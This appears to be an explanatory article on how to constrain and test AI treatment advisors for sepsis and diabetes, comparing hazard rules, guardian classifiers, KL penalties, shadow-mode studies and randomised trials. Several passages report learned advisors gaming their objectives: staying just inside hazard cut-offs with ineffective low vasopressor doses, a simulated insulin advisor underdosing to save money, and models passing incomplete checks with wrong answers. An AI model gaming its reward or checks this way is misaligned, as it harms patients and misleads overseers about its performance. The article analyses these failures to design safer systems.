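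The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach for generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of risk. Monitoring after release would be particularly useful for advisors that depart from existing practice, because so few patients in the records available before release received the recommended treatment.

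## Alternatives to a fixed constraint, and when to loosen it

A recommendation's distance from expert practice is only an indirect measure of its danger. A designer who knows which mistakes are dangerous can forbid them and leave the advisor free to recommend anything else, however unusual.

### Forbidding specific hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with intensive care doctors to define four hazards for the AI Clinician sepsis system, each an apparent overdose or underdose. They then counted how often clinicians had taken these actions at 984,269 decision points in hospital records.

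| Hazard | Decision points where it could occur | How often clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 mmHg, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95, but the highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, but no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, but the highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

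The first row shows how a rule against hazards differs from a closeness constraint. An advisor that copied the majority would have left very low blood pressure untreated, while a rule against that hazard would have moved the advice away from existing practice.

But the clinicians may have had good reasons. They left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues also suspect that the data still included some dying patients receiving only comfort care, despite efforts to exclude them. Clinicians sometimes keep blood pressure high deliberately, for example after certain brain haemorrhages.

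The AI Clinician recommended a hazardous action at 20,079 decision points, compared with 21,489 for clinicians. The researchers then retrained it, subtracting 30 from the reward whenever an action met one of the four definitions of hazardous. The new version recommended hazardous actions at 18,929 decision points, or 1.9% of the total, compared with 2.2% for clinicians.

That is a modest improvement, given that software can detect these hazards from a few measurements. A large enough estimated benefit can outweigh a penalty. If the software had instead checked every recommendation against a hard rule before displaying it, the number would have fallen to zero. The designer would then have to decide what the software should display in place of a blocked recommendation. Showing no dose and explaining why seems safer than showing the next-best dose, because the doctor may know that this patient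 is an exception.

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of the original version at 99.5, the retrained version at 90 and the clinicians at 0. They concluded that the added safety reduced performance only slightly. But if they used the 2018 study's scale, 99.5 means that almost nobody would die. The counts of hazardous actions are more believable, because they don't depend on predicting what would have happened to patients.

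### What a list of hazards misses

A list of dangers covers only those someone thought to define. Festor and colleagues say their list omits, among other things, giving rapid infusions of fluid to patients with heart failure or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

Any list of hazards also needs cut-offs, and an advisor can learn to stay just on the permitted side of them. The first hazard applies when a patient receives no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour. After retraining, the AI Clinician recommended low vasopressor doses more often, perhaps to treat low blood pressure. But any dose takes the patient outside the definition, even if it is too small to raise blood pressure.

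Harm can also build up from steps that are each harmless on their own. The simulated insulin advisor that saved money by giving slightly too little at every step would have passed a check for dangerous single doses. A list of hazards also would not protect patients from a treatment that is slightly worse than usual care for everyone, because each decision could look safe even if the treatment caused one extra death per 100 patients.

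### Combining hazards with a limit on unfamiliar situations

A designer can forbid known dangers and also restrict the advisor to situations that the records cover. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a classifier, which they call a guardian, to recognise combinations of patient state and treatment that are unlike those in the records.
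2. Build a model from the records that predicts how a patient's state changes after each treatment.
3. Use that model to search for the policy π with the highest expected reward V_r(π), subject to

V_g(π) ≤ c_g and V_j(π) ≤ c_j for every safety cost j

V_g is the expected number of unfamiliar steps, with later steps counting for less. Each V_j is the expected total of one safety cost. In the sepsis experiment, one cost applied when oxygen saturation fell below 92% and the other when urine output fell below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The designer chooses the limits c_g and c_j.

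Like a penalty on occupancy measures, the guardian takes account of where treatment leads as well as the treatment itself.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 intensive care stays. The table compares versions with and without each kind of limit.

| | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | | 73.5 | 6.3% |
| Neither limit | almost 0% | 7.4 | not given |
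| Safety costs only | almost 0% | 7.7 | not given |
| Guardian only | 57% | 112.3 | 2.3% |
| Both | 55% | 111.0 | 1.4% |

Without the guardian, adding the safety costs did little to improve the estimated reward. Safety costs are of little use if the software wrongly predicts that a strange treatment will keep oxygen and urine output normal. With the guardian, adding them lowered the estimated reward by about 1% and lowered estimated mortality.

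The paper's headline figure, a 78% reduction in mortality, comes from the fall from 6.3% to 1.4%. This is an estimate from patient records, so it is subject to the usual problem of confounding. The starting figure of 6.3% also looks low for sepsis in intensive care, since 16.4% of patients in the data used to test the AI Clinician died in hospital.

The limits also apply to the average across patients, so a limit of one low-oxygen reading per patient allows 19 patients to have none and the twentieth to have 20. A hospital would probably want a second limit on the worst cases.

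Yan and colleagues prove that the policy will probably stay in the familiar region if there are enough records, but their formula seems to require too few. For a 5% chance of drawing that region wrongly and a margin of 0.01 between the two error rates in the proof, it requires only 13 records, while Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such bounds, would require about 15,000. The sepsis dataset meets either requirement, although repeated records from the same patient are not independent.

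### Matching the constraint to the evidence

A single penalty strength applies equally to well-studied and barely studied decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gives a reason to separate them. It found that a sepsis model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than clinicians' decisions, but that the recommendations appeared to be of lower quality where clinicians might most need support. On written descriptions of complex cases, the AI tended to do worse than clinicians, who made suboptimal decisions most of the time. A constraint loose enough to be useful in ordinary cases could therefore be too loose in complex ones.

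The speed of feedback matters as well as the amount of data. Consider a treatment that lasts 24 hours. A good departure gains 1 point an hour, a bad one loses 1 point an hour, and only 30% of departures are good. If clinicians notice a bad departure after t hours and return to usual care, the average result is

0.3 × 24 − 0.7 × t

If they never notice, t is 24 and the unreliable advice leads to an average loss of 9.6 points. If they notice within 2 hours, the same advice leads to an average gain of 5.8 points. The break-even point is about 10 hours.

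This supports looser limits for treatments with quick, measurable effects, such as insulin, but only if the harm is reversible. If every bad departure also does 10 points of permanent damage before anyone notices, the 5.8-point gain becomes a 1.2-point loss. Very low glucose can cause permanent damage, so an insulin advisor might be free to make small changes but have a strict limit on large dose increases.

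The quick measurement must also reflect what matters to the patient. Blood pressure responds to a vasopressor within minutes, so the doctor can soon see whether the drug is raising it, but not whether the patient is more likely to survive.

A designer could build this into the software by allowing a departure only if

estimated gain − k × standard error > 0

with a larger k where mistakes are irreversible. A departure with an estimated gain of 2 and a standard error of 1.2 would pass with k at 1 and fail with k at 2. The standard error measures only chance variation, though, so the designer should also subtract an allowance for confounding. One way to set that allowance is to look at how far estimates from similar records have missed the results of later trials.

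### Penalising only doubtful cases

Researchers who train image generators have tried varying the KL penalty in a similar way. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to raise one score, such as how accurately an image reproduces requested text, and also ranks each image with two other scoring models. If an image ranks much higher on the training score than on the others, its training score is suspect. The method applies the KL penalty only to the most suspect images, about 10% of the total.

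The method also regularly replaces the reference model with the current one and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest, which complicates the comparison. The table shows the results for two training goals. The quality score comes from a model that predicts human preferences and was not used in training.

| | Text accuracy | Quality after text training | Accuracy on complex scenes | Quality after scene training |
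|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58% | 9.70 | 63% | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 92% | 8.32 | 94% | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 86% | 9.89 | 81% | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the variety reward | 91% | 9.22 | 95% | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 92% | 9.75 | 95% | 9.27 |

The full method matched the accuracy of training without a penalty and avoided most of the loss in quality. However, selective penalties and reference updates alone left quality below its starting level, so part of the benefit came from the variety reward, which has no obvious equivalent in medicine.

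An experiment by He and colleagues also shows that a uniform penalty can limit how much a model improves. They trained models on scenes with one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model produced the right number 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with a strong penalty on every image, 28% for one trained with no penalty, and 38% for one trained with GARDO.

A medical version could use several models of patient outcomes and tighten the constraint where their predictions differ. This would catch some errors that come from small samples, but not errors that all the models share, such as those caused by the same confounding at every hospital. He et al. had an advantage here because their scoring models measured different things.

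Updating the reference is riskier. If 1% of decisions are hazardous and each new policy can diverge by up to 0.02 from the last, the hazardous share can reach about 3.6% after one round, 8% after two and 14% after three. Each step looks small because the software measures it from the previous one. A designer can prevent this by also limiting the total distance from the original practice, or by updating the reference only after a departure has been shown to work in patients.

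### Why language-model developers can drop the penalty

Developers who train reasoning models without a KL penalty can rely on automatic checks instead. He and colleagues point out that a program can often check a mathematical solution or a piece of code directly. If the check is reliable, the penalty adds little protection, because a high score means a good answer even if the reference model would have written something very different.

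The check has to cover the whole task, or the model may learn to pass it with wrong answers, as in the digit-replacement experiment. A complete check is easier to arrange for arithmetic than for medicine.

In septic shock, the most important outcome, survival, is known only weeks later and depends on dozens of decisions. In *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial (VASSPR)*, Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) calculated that they would need about 2,050 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33% to 27.6%. Detecting a fall of 1 percentage point would take roughly 60,000 patients. A language model can receive that many graded answers during training, but no hospital could test each of an advisor's departures from expert practice on that many patients. Confounding would remain a problem however long researchers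 waited, unless they assigned treatments at random.

### Silent running and supervised use

Trust in a departure from practice can grow in stages. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software makes recommendations for current patients, but their clinicians don't see the advice. In supervised use, clinicians see the advice and decide whether to follow it. A randomised trial then tests whether the departure helps patients.

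Imperial College London planned this sequence for the AI Clinician. The first study would run the system silently in two groups of British hospitals before showing its recommendations to clinicians, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. Syfrah's *NCT05287477* (2022), a copy of the trial registration, says the study began in March 2022 and planned to include 15 patients.

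Doctors would give their own preferred doses before and after seeing the system's, and rate its doses on a scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The researchers also planned to measure delays, freezes and missing data. These matter because a recommendation that suited the patient three hours ago may be a bad one now.

The second study would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a planned total of 64 participants and describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists planned dates of February to June 2023, a status of "unknown" and no updates since February 2023. According to the study's registration, the silent testing had already been done. But as of early December 2026, the researchers do not appear to have published results from either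 study, so there is still no public evidence of how the AI Clinician affects patients, eight years after its first publication.

Good results from studies this small would support only the next stage of testing. If none of 15 patients received a dangerous recommendation, the true share of patients who would receive one could still be as high as 18%. Silent running also can't show whether departing from expert practice would have helped, because nobody acts on the AI's recommendations.

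Supervised use produces data on patient outcomes, but doctors choose which patients receive the unusual treatment. If they follow the advice mainly for patients who are already improving, those patients will do better than the rest even if the treatment has no effect. Supervised use is therefore better suited to finding errors, such as advice that overlooks a patient's heart failure, than to measuring whether the treatment works.

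### Testing the departure itself

A trial that compares hospitals with and without an advisor can easily miss the effect of the advisor's departures from existing practice. Suppose the advisor departs from practice for one patient in ten, and doctors follow half of those departures. If each one they follow lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points, the death rate falls by 2.5 points among the patients for whom the advisor departs from practice, but by only 0.25 points among all patients. A trial of all patients would therefore need about 100 times as many participants as a trial of only those patients. The narrower trial would have to screen ten patients to find each participant, but it would still need only a tenth as many admissions.

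To run the narrower trial, the software could show nothing unless its advice differed from the clinician's plan, and then decide at random whether to show that advice. Cleveland Clinic is piloting related technology. Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* describes a 300-patient study in which software in the electronic record randomly assigns patients to early or standard vasopressin. The study's first aim is to test whether the two groups actually start the drug at different times.

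Research on when to start vasopressin shows why this last stage is necessary. Patients whose treatment matched the rule that Kalimouttou and colleagues derived had 19% lower odds of dying and 53% lower odds of needing dialysis. *ABC's of AI*, a guide to interpreting AI studies, advises caution because the mortality benefit was larger than earlier research would suggest. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The comparison is imperfect because those trials mostly tested whether to give the drugs, while the rule is about when to start vasopressin.

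Kalimouttou and colleagues looked for hidden bias by testing for effects that shouldn't exist, such as an effect of matching the rule on whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. They found no significant effect, but the interval ran from 6% lower odds to 44% higher, so the test could have missed a moderate bias. When they accounted for differences between hospitals and intensive care units in the Pennsylvania group, the odds of death were 13% lower among patients whose care matched the rule, and the interval barely included no effect. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

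VASSPR tested the general idea of starting vasopressin earlier. Each of its 13 hospitals alternated monthly between adding vasopressin when the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until they reached 0.4. Doctors could make exceptions. Peltan and colleagues chose both thresholds from within the range of usual care, so the trial could test a large difference in timing without asking doctors to go outside that range.

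This appears to be the trial of 3,959 patients that found no benefit from earlier vasopressin. How strongly it counts against the learned rule depends on how small an effect it could detect. The planners expected that 70% of patients would need enough medication for the strategies to matter, and that 40% of those patients would die. If earlier treatment really lowered the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 35% in that group and by about 3.5 percentage points across the whole trial. Under the planners' assumptions, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 3.9 points. The result makes a benefit much larger than that unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a fall of 1 or 2 points.

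Testing the learned rule itself would require a trial in which some patients receive vasopressin when the rule recommends it and others when they reach a fixed threshold. If the two groups did equally well, a hospital could reasonably use the simpler threshold.

According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The ARISE FLUIDS trial compared a similar approach with giving more fluid first, and survival was about the same. *Arise fluids* (2026) reports that the largest earlier trial of restricted fluids stopped early because it was unlikely to show a benefit.

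The AI Clinician's developers estimated that it could reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. ARISE FLUIDS, which enrolled 1,000 patients according to St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, was too small to rule out a reduction of that size. If 20% of patients die, a 10% relative reduction is 2 percentage points, while the margin of error in a trial that size is about 5 points. The trial also gave everyone in a group the same broad strategy, so it could not test the system's choice of dose for each patient.

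Insulin dosing is easier to study, because a sensor can track glucose all day and a trial doesn't have to wait for deaths. In 2020, Nimri and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 108 young people with type 1 diabetes. Software guided insulin adjustments for half of them, and specialist doctors did so for the rest. The two groups spent similar shares of the day in the target glucose range, 50.2% with the software and 51.6% with the doctors. The trial tested whether the software was about as good as specialists, but it did not isolate the cases where the two would have chosen different doses, so it can't show whether the software's departures were improvements.

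When a departure succeeds in a trial, the designer should loosen the constraint only as far as the trial supports. A trial showing that vasopressin helps at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 would not justify starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.02, or using it in children if the trial enrolled only adults. The software could treat the tested strategy as the new reference for similar patients and keep the old limits everywhere else.
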